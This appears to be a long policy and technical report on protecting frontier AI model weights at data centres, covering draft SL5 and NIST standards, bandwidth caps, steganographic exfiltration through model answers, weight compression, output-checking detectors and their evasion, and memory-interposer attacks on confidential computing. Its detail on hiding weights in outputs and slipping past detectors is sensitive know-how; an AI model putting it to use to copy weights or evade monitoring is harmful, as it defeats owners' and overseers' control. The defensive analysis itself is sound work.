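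Researchers constantly write experimental code, and no company can review all of it, so the draft uses two layers. Code enters a Weight Enclave only after someone has tested and cryptographically signed it, and nobody may program interactively there. Less closely reviewed code runs on confined machines in the wider SL5 Network, where it cannot reach the weights. For example, a covered model might design an experiment inside the enclave and send out a short plan for a weaker model to execute.

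Hardware at the enclave's boundary enforces an outbound bandwidth cap, which limits how much data can leave in a given time. The cap is the last line of defence, since it slows a theft even if nobody notices it and every other control has failed. It works only if the model is far larger than the outputs the company needs to send out. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping those outputs small, for example by discarding a model's intermediate reasoning and releasing only the answer. They do not give a figure for the cap, because it depends on the model's size and on how long a theft would have to take.

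The SL5 Network can extend to other data centres and to offices as far away as San Francisco, provided that each site meets the full standard. At the boundary of each site, all traffic passes through two encryptors in series, from different manufacturers. If one has a flaw or a back door, the other still protects the data. Using two makes the link less reliable, because under the draft these devices are expected to fail closed, which cuts the link whenever either one breaks. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the link is down for 17.5 hours a year, compared with 8.8 hours for a single encryptor. The task force is still looking for a safe way to add spares.

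Two Weight Enclaves may not connect to each other directly. Anything too large for the cap has to travel between them on encrypted drives, so staff will sometimes carry the weights out of the building on drives that a thief would want. Because a drive is useless without its key, and the draft requires two people to approve any operation on the weights, the courier is a smaller risk than whoever controls the keys.

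The draft requires any enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, even if encrypted, to run through hardened conduit with alarms. The US government requires this only for unencrypted traffic.

Incoming data is also a danger, because an attacker can plant text or code in it that corrupts a model trained on it. New data stays in a physically separate staging area while software screens it and people review whatever the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no known screening method is reliable against a sophisticated attacker.

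### Machines and their suppliers

In an ordinary server, the main processor and its operating system (together called the host) control the accelerators. The draft assumes that an attacker has taken over the host, so each accelerator has to protect itself. Data reaches the accelerator encrypted. The accelerator blocks the host's access to the memory needed for the computation, then decrypts the data and computes. It encrypts the result before restoring the host's access. This order is essential because a compromised host could copy any unencrypted data in memory it could access.

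The links between accelerators also carry encrypted data. Each chip checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware, the built-in software that starts it, and refuses to run unsigned programs. It also proves its identity and configuration by attestation before another chip or a data owner sends it anything. Despite these signatures, a hostile host could leak data by running approved operations in an order that nobody approved. To prevent this, the firmware can check the order, or engineers can combine many operations into a single program and verify it as a whole.

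Data has to be unencrypted while a chip computes on it, so the draft requires tamper protection for the computing cores and memory as well as for the part that stores the keys. A chip that detects tampering might erase its contents. No accelerator on the market offers all of this protection. Nvidia's Blackwell family, which includes the GB300, relies on the host's processor for part of its isolation, and chip makers exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. A campus built with today's chips therefore cannot meet the draft's requirements, even if its buildings are secure. Buyers have to negotiate these features years ahead, before the chip design goes to the factory.

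The supply-chain rules are less detailed than the rest and mostly refer to existing NIST guidance. Owners keep an inventory of suppliers, pass their requirements down to subcontractors and inspect critical hardware with X-rays and electrical tests. Before accepting a delivery of accelerators, they test a sample to confirm that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chips reject unsigned firmware.

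Testing a sample of chips is a poor way to find a few that someone has altered, though it can show whether a type of chip works as its maker promised. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would hold up to about 108,000 GPUs. If an attacker had altered ten of them and the operator tested 1%, the chance of picking at least one would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. To raise that chance to 90%, the operator would have to test about a fifth of the delivery, more than 20,000 chips, and the test would also have to recognise the alteration. Controlling who handles the chips in transit is therefore likely to protect the site better than testing them on arrival.

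### Why a sound design is not proof

The draft shows that a coherent design is possible. An outside attacker who steals a password has no connection through which to use it, and malicious code that reaches an enclave cannot run without a signature. If the attacker also obtains a signature, the bandwidth cap still limits how much data can leave. The design is also specific enough for critics to point to particular gaps, which is hard to do with a company's general assurance that it takes security seriously.

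The draft contains no evidence on whether the design would withstand an attack. Nobody seems to have built a site to this design or hired a skilled team to try to break into one. NIST's catalogue requires an organisation to test whether data can escape but lets it choose how often, and the draft also leaves that interval to the owner.

Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether even two encryptors can protect a long-distance link against a state. The US government has stronger encryptors for its own use, and a campus abroad would probably need the government's cooperation to get them. Thiergart and colleagues also ask whether suitable accelerators will exist in time, and whether a Weight Enclave needs its own building or only its own room or rack.

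The question of who approves a building may be the most awkward one for a campus abroad. Under the draft, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the building, and the task force itself doubts that this gives meaningful assurance. An American developer with halls in Abu Dhabi would in effect be vouching for its own security to both governments. The draft is good enough to plan a building from, but a certificate based on it would give Washington little evidence that the building was secure.

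### NIST's draft and the older standards

The US government has started more cautiously. In July 2026, NIST published its first public draft on the subject, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), in response to a call for such standards in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Comments closed on 25 September, and NIST did not appear to have published a revised version by early December.

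NIST's draft divides a data centre's computing into four zones. Users and administrators connect through the access zone, where a gateway sorts their requests. The computing zone contains the accelerators that train and run the models. The data storage zone holds the training data and the models. Administrators use the management zone to configure and monitor everything else.

An attacker who takes over the management zone can do exceptional damage, because it connects to the small computers used to control each server remotely. These computers can change a server's firmware, and malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and replacing the disk. On shared machines, a customer may find the previous customer's data in uncleared GPU memory. In a distillation attack, a customer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. None of the barriers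 in the SL5 draft would stop this attack on a public service. Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging and screening requests, which at least gives the operator a chance to notice the attack.

The draft's other recommendations are general, such as checking every request as if an intruder might have sent it, using confidential computing and requiring human approval for critical actions. It does not grade attackers or set thresholds, so nobody could use it to rate a site. It also proposes that data centres monitor their own compliance continuously and let users, operators and exporters see the results. This would suit a campus abroad, which the exporting government cannot easily inspect.

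The draft deliberately covers only the computing environment. A related project is meant to cover the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff. The draft describes supply-chain and insider threats but offers no programme against them. Much of a state's advantage over a criminal gang is its ability to send people, and the draft omits most of the defences against that. NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, but as the law firm Wiley Rein notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the agency's publications often end up in government contracts.

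The older standards that most data centres follow were not written with AI training in mind, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). The paper compares several of them, including SP 800-53, with the needs of a site where one company trains its own frontier models. Ordinary security equipment, for example, inspects traffic at the edge of a network, but most traffic in a training cluster runs between accelerators, too fast for current tools to inspect. The paper also finds that the standards require too little protection for the management network and contain little on radio emissions outside classified sites.

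Its most useful finding for weight theft concerns checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training so that the run can resume after a fault. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in the largest data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, so long runs have to save checkpoints often. Each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out, and existing standards do not protect it well enough. A thief can steal one before training ends, and an operator who guards only the final file leaves many near-copies exposed in storage.

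The think tank also asked for a shared vocabulary and response plans for incidents such as weight theft. NIST now plans to revise its general guidance on incident response to cover AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

RAND has published its SL3 checklist, but two other texts do not seem to be public yet. One is a wider government framework for AI data-centre security, and the other is AI705, the task force's adaptation of ICD 705 to AI sites. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop lists talks on both, with Bennett Tomlinson of the agency's AI centre speaking on the framework. In Europe, the standards body ETSI has set requirements for AI computing platforms, including access control and data protection, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*.

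IAPS recommended developing a standard in phases, from current good practice up to defence against states. Such a standard could help governments write export conditions and help companies reassure their insurers. The parts published so far leave a gap at SL4, which seems to have nothing more detailed than RAND's 2024 benchmark. This is a particular problem for campuses abroad, because SL3 is too weak against a state's standard operations and nobody can yet buy the chips needed for SL5.

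### One campus with three uses

Suppose that one developer occupies three parts of a campus like the one in Abu Dhabi. Researchers and start-ups work in a science park, one hall runs a model for the public, and another trains the next model, which the developer has classed as covered. The training hall is a Weight Enclave. Around it lies the rest of the SL5 Network, with the developer's own research desks and experiment machines. The two drafts together suggest these connections:

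| Connection | Allowed? | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Science park – internet | Yes | Ordinary office security |
| Public service – internet | Yes | Through a gateway that logs and screens requests |
| Science park – public service | Yes | Through the same gateway, like any other customer |
| Science park – SL5 Network | No | Outside data waits in the staging area for screening |
| Public service – SL5 Network | No | Same rule for data coming in |
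| SL5 Network – training hall | Yes | Signed code goes in, and capped output comes out |
| Training hall – enclave at another site | No | Large transfers go on encrypted drives |
| SL5 Network – developer's office elsewhere | Yes | Two encryptors, and the office must be a Red Zone |
| Power and cooling controls – all of these | Undecided | NIST's draft excludes them, and the SL5 draft lists shared systems as an open question |

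The item in the last row could make the others ineffective. If one control system runs the pumps for both halls, a technician who services the public hall may be able to shut down the training hall. Giving the training hall its own controllers and maintenance accounts would cost little in a new building, and an owner would be unwise to wait for either draft to require them.

Most tenants of the science park would hardly notice the arrangement, but researchers who study the internals of a covered model would have to enter a Red Zone, hand over their code for testing and signing, and wait for results to come out through the cap. The developer could build a Red Zone room in the park, but that would put the strictest part of the site inside the most open one. It would be simpler to put the room beside the training hall and let the few approved visitors walk there. For everyone else, the developer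 could offer a less sensitive model outside the SL5 Network.

The hall for the public service has to face the internet, so no covered model can run there. Thiergart asked in 2025 whether companies could keep running models at all under SL5. The draft she co-wrote a year later lets them run covered models internally but leaves no way to offer those models to the public. A developer that wants to sell access to a new model must decide that the model does not need SL5, then move it to the public hall. The draft lets the developer make that decision alone, even though it cannot sell access to a model it classes as covered. A government that made SL5 a condition of an export licence would therefore need a say in which models are covered, or a developer could comply by classing none of its models as covered.

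The model in the public hall still needs protection from the people around it. Anthropic's paper on confidential inference describes three parties: the owner of the model, the owner of the data and the company that runs the machines. The two owners want to keep the weights and the data secret without trusting anyone else, and the company wants to assure them that it cannot see either. Methods for computing on encrypted data are still too slow for large models, so the weights have to be readable somewhere while the model runs. On a campus abroad, the company running the machines may be a foreign firm with ties to its government, and the model's owner then depends on the chips to stop that firm from reading the weights.

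RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) offers another option, an SL5 site that only runs finished models. The site relies on strict partitions and data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. RAND thinks builders could make such a site today with proven technology, but its connections would be limited and its software fixed. It recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The restrictions would rule out a public chatbot service, though a government analyst could work with them.

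### The cost in research and training

Research that needs access to the weights, such as studying or adjusting the model, would slow down the most. AI researchers tend to work by changing a few lines of code and running them again. If testing and signing took one working day, a researcher who used to try five versions a day could try only one. The confined machines outside the enclave reduce this delay, but only for experiments that don't need access to a covered model.

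The building requirements could also make it harder to recruit and keep staff. Thiergart warned in 2025 that the strict compartments usual in US secret programmes would slow AI companies prohibitively, and that frontier engineers would refuse to move to the desert to be near the machines. The draft responds by allowing SL5 offices in cities, so a developer could train in Abu Dhabi with most of its staff in San Francisco. Staff in those offices would work in windowless rooms without phones or video calls, and nobody could do the protected work from home. A company would probably lose some staff if it imposed these conditions and its rivals did not.

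Training across several sites is affected more, because the SL5 draft forbids a direct link between enclaves. Sites that train one model together have to keep exchanging the corrections they calculate for its weights. Microsoft connects distant data centres by dedicated fibre so that they can train one model almost in real time, according to Guo and Tomlinson, who treat the connection as a risk to manage. Two halls exchanging corrections once a minute over a cable would do so 1,440 times a day, while a courier with a drive might manage one exchange a day. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at a task, might work with one exchange a day, but they call the idea speculative and accept that the rule may make training across sites infeasible.

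The draft confines each enclave to "a single physical facility" but does not seem to settle whether several neighbouring halls count as one facility. The answer determines how much the rule would restrict a large campus. If the term means one building, a training run in Abu Dhabi could use only one of the 100 MW halls, or at most about 54,000 GPUs. If it covers the whole 1 GW cluster, the limit is ten times higher. That difference would matter greatly to a developer choosing where to train its next model.

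In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) listed the losses they wanted to prevent and removed every function the site could do without, rather than adding controls to a normal data centre. Their design tolerates delays and works intermittently. It runs fixed software without networking on custom equipment, and very few people work on the site. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose site has limited potential. A campus that trains models, serves the public and hosts visiting researchers is highly general-purpose, so by their reasoning its owner would do better to put the most valuable weights in a small separate facility than to try to harden the whole campus.

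## Calculations and experiments on copying weights over a network

How tight the SL5 draft's bandwidth cap needs to be depends on how small a thief can make the model before sending it and how long the theft can go unnoticed. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) gives a short formula combining these factors and reports tests of how far models can shrink.

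### How long a theft takes

The thief in their model has already broken into a server that runs a language model for the public, and can read the unencrypted weights. The defender inspects all outgoing traffic and blocks whatever does not look like a normal answer. The thief therefore hides the weights inside answers, for example by choosing between words that would fit equally well, a technique known as steganography. Fake customers collect the answers and extract the hidden data. The number of days this takes is

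T = M × c / (E × N × s)

where

- M is the size of the model in bits
- c is the fraction of that size that remains after compression
- E is the number of bits the service sends each user per day
- N is the number of accounts the thief controls
- s is the share of the output bits that can carry hidden data

Brown and colleagues call c the "compression ratio", which is easy to misread because a smaller c means more compression. For 16-fold compression, c is 1/16. If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing the theft each day, a theft that takes T days goes unnoticed with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. Copying only part of the model counts as a failure for the thief.

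The bottom of the fraction is the amount of data the thief can smuggle out per day, so the formula also works for a site with a cap. As an illustration, take the 2-terabyte model from earlier and a cap of 1 megabit per second, and suppose that the thief can use all of it:

1.6 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 185 days.

Compressing the model 16-fold cuts the time needed to copy its weights from about 185 days to about 12, and compressing it 100-fold cuts the time to about 2 days. If the chance of detection is 1% each day, the thief's chance of finishing undetected is about 16% without compression (0.99¹⁸⁵) and about 89% with 16-fold compression (0.99¹²).

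The chance of detection matters at least as much as compression, and nobody has measured it. Brown and colleagues assume it is 0.1% a day. At that rate, the thief in the example succeeds 83% of the time without compression. At 5% a day, the uncompressed theft almost always fails, but theft with 16-fold compression still succeeds slightly more than half the time. The rate is also unlikely to stay fixed, because sending more data each day or compressing a huge model on the victim's own servers makes the thief easier to spot. A cap gives the defender more time, but does little good unless the defender uses that time to look for the thief.

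### How far a model can shrink

Engineers already compress models to make them cheaper to run, but the compressed model still has to run fast. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it after the theft with further training, which costs far less than training a model from scratch. Brown and colleagues tested this on two small open models from the Qwen2 family, scoring them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives about 25%.

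| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4% |
| 7 billion weights | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2% |
| | 1.52 | 11 | 48.5% |

At 1.15 bits per weight, the smaller model lost only 1.6 points on the exam after repair training on a billion tokens (words or parts of words), about 0.01% of the original training data. Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. When a leading conventional method compressed the same model to this size, it scored at chance level. A model that started from random numbers and received the same repair training also scored no better than chance, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed weights. The exam doesn't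 measure all of the damage. On ordinary web text, the repaired model's uncertainty about the next token, expressed as an effective number of choices, was about 50% higher than the original's.

The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.52 bits per weight, or about half of its lead over random guessing. The two tests are hard to compare because the larger model received only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth as many as the smaller one. More training might have recovered much of the loss, but that is speculation.

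The claim that thieves could compress weights 100-fold with little loss is an extrapolation, based mainly on Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights. Brown and colleagues compressed it 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight. The compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals, but they lacked the resources to test whether the model still worked. A model can have a small average error in its weights and still answer badly if the errors fall in the weights that most affect its output. In another family of models, the larger ones also compressed with less error, which is some reason to take the claim seriously.

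The evidence for milder compression of large models is better. *CCQ* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese company Baidu compressed models to between 2 and 2.75 bits per weight with minimal loss of accuracy. Baidu released a 2-bit version of a model with 300 billion weights. At 2 bits per weight, the trillion-weight model in the example takes up 250 gigabytes. Copying it out under the cap would take 23 days and have a 79% chance of success.

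The evidence is weaker below 2 bits per weight. *BTC-LLM* (2025) describes a model with 13 billion weights at 0.8 bits each and claims that accuracy holds up at this size, but that claim is relative to the same method at 1.11 bits, not to the uncompressed model. According to *1-Bit Wonder* (2026), researchers still disagree about very low precision, with some finding almost no loss and others finding substantial damage below 6 bits.

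Owners should plan in bits per weight rather than in compression ratios such as "16-fold", which depend on the starting precision. Some leading models, such as Kimi-K2, already use reduced-precision weights. If a developer stores a model at 4 bits per weight, a thief who compresses it to 1 bit shrinks it only 4-fold. A cautious owner would treat 2 bits as demonstrated for large models and 1 bit as likely. Nobody has shown that a large model still works at 0.1 bits, but an owner whose weights must stay secret for years might want to allow for it.

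### Research halls and public services

A cap on outgoing data has to leave room for the site's legitimate output. If a thousand researchers in a closed hall each take out ten pages of text a day, the amount that Brown and colleagues assume for an average user, the hall sends out 240 million bits a day, or less than 3 kilobits per second. At that rate, sending out the 2-terabyte model would take 183 years. It would take 11 years if the model were compressed 16-fold and almost two if it were compressed 100-fold, by which time newer models would probably have overtaken it. Charts, logs and code would add to the traffic. If the cap had to allow ten times as much output, a thief could send out the model compressed 100-fold in about two months.

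A public service with 100 million daily users, each receiving ten pages, sends out 3 terabytes of text a day, which is more than the whole model. A cap that lets such a service operate cannot by itself stop a thief who controls much of the traffic. Brown and colleagues assume a more modest thief, with at most 200,000 fake accounts, who can hide one bit of stolen data in every ten bits of output. Their figures for a model with 1.8 trillion weights give these times:

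| What an average user receives each day | Time without compression | Time with 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| The same plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

These are fast cases because they use upper limits for both the number of accounts and the share of hidden bits. The 32-fold compression is also slightly stronger than the setting that made the small Qwen2 model lose 8 points. But the type of output matters far more than the compression. Adding images, speech and video increases the traffic more than 38,000-fold. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest separating the language model's servers from those that produce speech and pictures, so that the operator can limit traffic from the servers holding the valuable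 weights to what text requires.

The operator can also compress the answers. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an early proposal for such caps, describes placing a weaker model outside the protected hall to predict what the strong model will write. The hall then sends only the corrections. In the essay's example, a future 100-terabyte model writes a short book for every person on Earth. Sending all the books would take 10 terabytes, a tenth of the model's size, at 0.1 bits per token, but 100 terabytes at 1 bit per token. The accompanying experiment got below 1 bit per token, but 0.1 seemed out of reach without further measures. Redwood Research put the chance that caps could cheaply force thieves to defeat a site's physical security at about 25%, and the chance that they would be a useful extra defence at about 60%. These are rough guesses that no security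 expert had reviewed.

Compression of this kind has since improved. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answers more briefly before compressing them, which reduced them to about 3% of their original size. An operator that had been sending plain text could make the cap about 33 times tighter, which would more than cancel out a thief's 16-fold compression. The method requires extra computation, and customers receive a shortened answer.

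The same paper describes a more extreme method, in which a small model improves its answer by asking a strong model ten yes-or-no questions, so that only ten bits have to leave the hall. On easier tests, the small model then solved 23–72% of the problems that it had failed but a stronger model had solved. But much of this gain came from the small model reconsidering its own answer. On a set of school maths problems, it recovered 23% with the strong model's answers and 19% when it answered its own questions. On a harder competition set, it did better without the strong model's answers. An operator that replaced ordinary answers with this method would probably still lose customers.

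A network cap does not stop a thief from carrying the weights out on a drive. Carrying 2 terabytes out of the building in ten minutes moves data at an average of 27 gigabits per second, about 27,000 times the cap in the example. Brown and colleagues exclude this case from their model. Redwood Research counts it as a big win if thieves have to steal the weights physically, which seems right for a well-guarded building. But on a campus where the landlord's staff can enter the halls, a tight cap may only lead the thief to recruit one of them.

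### Checking answers for hidden data

A public service that can't tighten its cap can still try to reduce s, the share of each answer that a thief can use. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes rerunning a random sample of answers on a separate, trusted server. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and then draws one, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A rerun with the same model, prompt and seed should draw the same tokens. A thief who hides data in an answer has to change some tokens, which then won't match the rerun.

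Even honest reruns do not match perfectly, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of their calculations, which can vary with how busy they are. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens could differ this way, and a thief can hide data among them. Rinberg and colleagues therefore scored how plausible each token was as an honest result, and calculated how much information a thief could send using only tokens that would pass. They tested models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. For the largest, Qwen3-30B, the check wrongly flagged very few honest tokens and left the thief less than 0.5% of the original capacity, so a theft that would have taken a day would take more than 200 days.

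Checking takes a moderate amount of computing, because a model can check a finished answer at least three times as fast as it can write one, and the operator needs to check only a sample. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. It is harder to keep the thief from controlling the checking server, altering the logs, predicting the sample or choosing the seeds. A developer with a hall in Abu Dhabi could run the checks in the United States, where it already has a copy of the model, but it would have to send customers' questions and answers there, and the host government may object.

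Turning these scores into a working alarm has proved difficult. The 2025 paper left open how to combine evidence from many tokens. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, first tried the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token in the most suspicious class. The alarm went off on nearly every stream of honest answers and never caught a thief who did not know the seed, because such a thief used only likely tokens, which the rule did not place in that class.

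The paper's own method accumulates evidence over many answers and gives more weight to a mismatch when the original choice was not close. It was calibrated on honest traffic to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%. In every trial, it caught a thief who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. A thief who knows the seed can restrict the changes to near-ties, where honest mismatches are common. On Qwen3-30B, the method never caught this thief within 250 answers, even at the highest rate tested, 0.03 bits per token.

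At that rate, a thief who tampered with every answer from a service producing 100 billion tokens a day would need about 14 years to copy out the 2-terabyte model, or 11 months with 16-fold compression. Over millions of answers, the alarm might also detect tampering that it missed over 250. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,400 tokens, or roughly a dozen pages. Rinberg and colleagues warn that a thief who has already copied an encrypted backup needs only the key. Caps and output checks protect the model because it is large, so an operator has to protect the keys in some other way.

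### Marking and disguising the weights

A forensic watermark is a hidden pattern in the weights that identifies where a copy came from. Brown and colleagues embedded a 128-bit code for the time and place in a single layer of a model, which took a tenth of a second on one GPU. They could still read the code without error after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens. They did not test the watermark against deliberate removal. The test also used far fewer tokens than their own repair method, which used up to a billion after compression had already changed the weights.

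A watermark doesn't stop the theft, and the owner can read it only after obtaining the stolen weights. If a foreign intelligence service runs its copy in secret, the owner may never get them. But adding a watermark takes so little effort that a developer could put a different one in the copy at each site. If the developer later obtained a stolen copy, it could tell whether the copy had come from Abu Dhabi or California, which would help settle a dispute between a tenant and a landlord over where the theft happened.

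Two other changes to the weights worked less well. Brown and colleagues retrained a small model to resist compression, but this made it only 3–10% harder to compress. They also examined regularly rewriting the weights in a mathematically equivalent form, so that pieces stolen on different days do not fit together. They found that a thief could undo the rewriting with standard linear algebra. Getting a single layer to work again was easy, though rebuilding the whole model at once was much harder.

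*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes a defence against an attacker who reads the weights from outside the server's software, for example by tapping the connection between the processor and the GPU or by reading GPU memory from a neighbouring machine. Serving software normally stores weights in long, continuous blocks, which makes a raw copy of the memory easy to interpret. CloakLM loads the layers in random order, scatters the blocks across memory and fills the connection with meaningless traffic.

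Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on models with 8 billion to 30 billion weights. Without it, they could reconstruct up to 11 gigabytes of a model from a memory copy in about eight hours, but with it they couldn't reconstruct even 64 megabytes in the same time. The extra traffic also meant that extracting 48 gigabytes over the connection took more than 8 minutes instead of 45 seconds. They emulated the tapping attack in software and tried it only on a small classifier with two possible answers. CloakLM reduced the reconstructed copy's accuracy from about 90% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

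The overhead is low. Loading takes about a second longer per gigabyte, and each reshuffle takes up to 3 seconds. Rare reshuffles have no measurable effect on the speed of answers. The protection is limited, and Jain and colleagues describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy". The weights are still unencrypted in memory, so a state that copied the whole memory could spend months on the puzzle rather than eight hours.

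CloakLM also works only if the server's operating system has not been compromised. It therefore does not protect against the thief assumed in the formula, who already controls the server, or against the compromised host that the SL5 draft assumes. It would suit a developer that trusts its own servers but not the neighbouring tenants or the landlord's technicians.

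## Laboratory attacks on the chips' own protections

Bandwidth caps and output checks require at least one machine that the thief does not control. If a local operator the developer does not trust manages every server, only the chips' own protections can keep the weights secret.

Confidential computing is a set of chip features meant to keep data unreadable to whoever runs the machine, even while the chip is processing it. These features supplement guards and vetted staff in a developer's own building, but in a rented hall in Abu Dhabi they have to protect the weights from the guards and staff, as well as from any contractor or intruder with physical access to a server.

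### From a fused key to a running model

Nvidia publishes only an outline of how its version works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the rest by intercepting messages between the software and an H100, a GPU from the generation before Blackwell. The H100 cannot protect a model by itself, because it relies on similar features in the server's main processor, which Intel or AMD makes. A protected session goes roughly like this:

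1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into fuses in the GPU, which nobody should be able to change afterwards. Only a security processor inside the GPU can read the key.
2. In the data hall, the main processor sets up a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory it encrypts. The operator can stop this virtual machine but should not be able to read its memory.
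3. The GPU starts and loads only firmware that Nvidia has signed.
4. The GPU and the virtual machine agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. The GPU then blocks the rest of the server from its protected memory.
5. The GPU signs an attestation report containing 64 measurements of its firmware and settings. The virtual machine compares them with Nvidia's reference values and asks an Nvidia server whether the GPU's certificates are still valid.
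6. The main processor signs a similar report about the virtual machine. If the owner of the weights accepts both reports, it sends the key that decrypts the weights.
7. The virtual machine encrypts the weights again with one of the shared keys and passes them to the GPU through ordinary memory. The GPU decrypts them, computes, and encrypts the results before they leave.

Jain and colleagues point out that the weights stay unencrypted in the GPU's own memory for as long as the service runs. That memory sits in the same sealed package as the processor. According to Gu and colleagues, opening the package to probe it would probably destroy the chip, and Nvidia does not promise protection against such an attack.

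The owner still has to trust the makers of the GPU (Nvidia) and the main processor, the factories that produced both chips, and its own software in the virtual machine. Much of this is hard to verify. With the GPU's protection on, 1,042 of about 4.2 million control addresses still returned data to the host, and Nvidia has not explained what most of them do. Some details of the commands sent to the GPU also passed through ordinary memory unencrypted. Gu and colleagues found no way to read weights from these leaks, but they could not inspect the closed-source software that moves the weights to the GPU. Confidential computing also does not protect against sabotage, since the operator can always switch the machine off.

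A large model needs many GPUs, and the links between them need protection too. Nvidia left those links unencrypted on the H100 generation to keep them fast. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) describes the Vera Rubin rack, the successor to the GB300, as the first to extend confidential computing across the whole rack, with every connection encrypted, so the GB300 racks cleared for G42 do not have this protection. Rubin racks have since entered production, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*, and the later phases in Abu Dhabi could use them. No independent test of the Rubin racks' protection seems to have been published yet.

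### Attacks through the memory slots

Since 2025, university researchers have published four attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the main processor and a memory module. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, and Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and Birmingham, both worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. The test-equipment maker Keysight (2025) compared the two. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) extended WireTap to DDR5, which current servers use. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026), published in September 2026, is a DDR5 successor to Battering RAM.

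| Attack | Hardware tested | Cost of the device | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel, DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | Protected data, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD, DDR4 | Under €50 | Protected data, with power to read and change Intel's protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD, DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
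| DDRop | Intel and AMD, DDR5 | Under $200 | Control of an Intel virtual machine and forged Intel attestation, with a smaller effect on AMD |

The attacks exploit design compromises that let the processors encrypt large amounts of memory quickly. The same data stored at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can recognise repeated values without knowing the key. The processor also cannot tell whether the data it reads back is current, so it accepts old data if an attacker has blocked an update. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare the memory to a locked notebook without dates or page numbers.

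The cost of equipment is no longer much of a barrier to these attacks. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for equipment to observe a server's memory, and built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. Their equipment was bulky and slowed the memory, which a careful operator might notice. The DDRop board, however, is compact, runs at full speed and takes minutes to install.

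TEE.fail requires control of the server's operating system as well as the device (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). DDRop requires similar control, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. A burglar would find it hard to get both physical access and this control, but a landlord who manages the servers already has them. KU Leuven names data-centre maintenance staff as one possible route for Battering RAM and warns that the attack leaves no trace.

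### Why the makers will not issue a patch

Intel said that WireTap and Battering RAM fall outside the scope of its memory encryption, as it had stated of such attacks in 2021. It did not plan to assign them a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw. An optional mode on newer Xeon processors adds some protection against attacks like Battering RAM. In a later notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel took the same position on DDR5 and listed three affected generations of server processors. AMD also considers these attacks out of scope and plans no firmware updates, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers. Both companies also called DDRop out of scope.

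The makers' position is consistent, and it suits a customer who trusts the cloud provider's building and worries mainly about hackers. But a developer who distrusts the provider needs protection in the situation that the makers exclude. Nvidia's part of the system assumes that an attacker can tamper with the connections between the processor and the GPU. However, the weights and their decryption key first pass through the virtual machine, whose security depends on Intel's or AMD's narrower guarantees.

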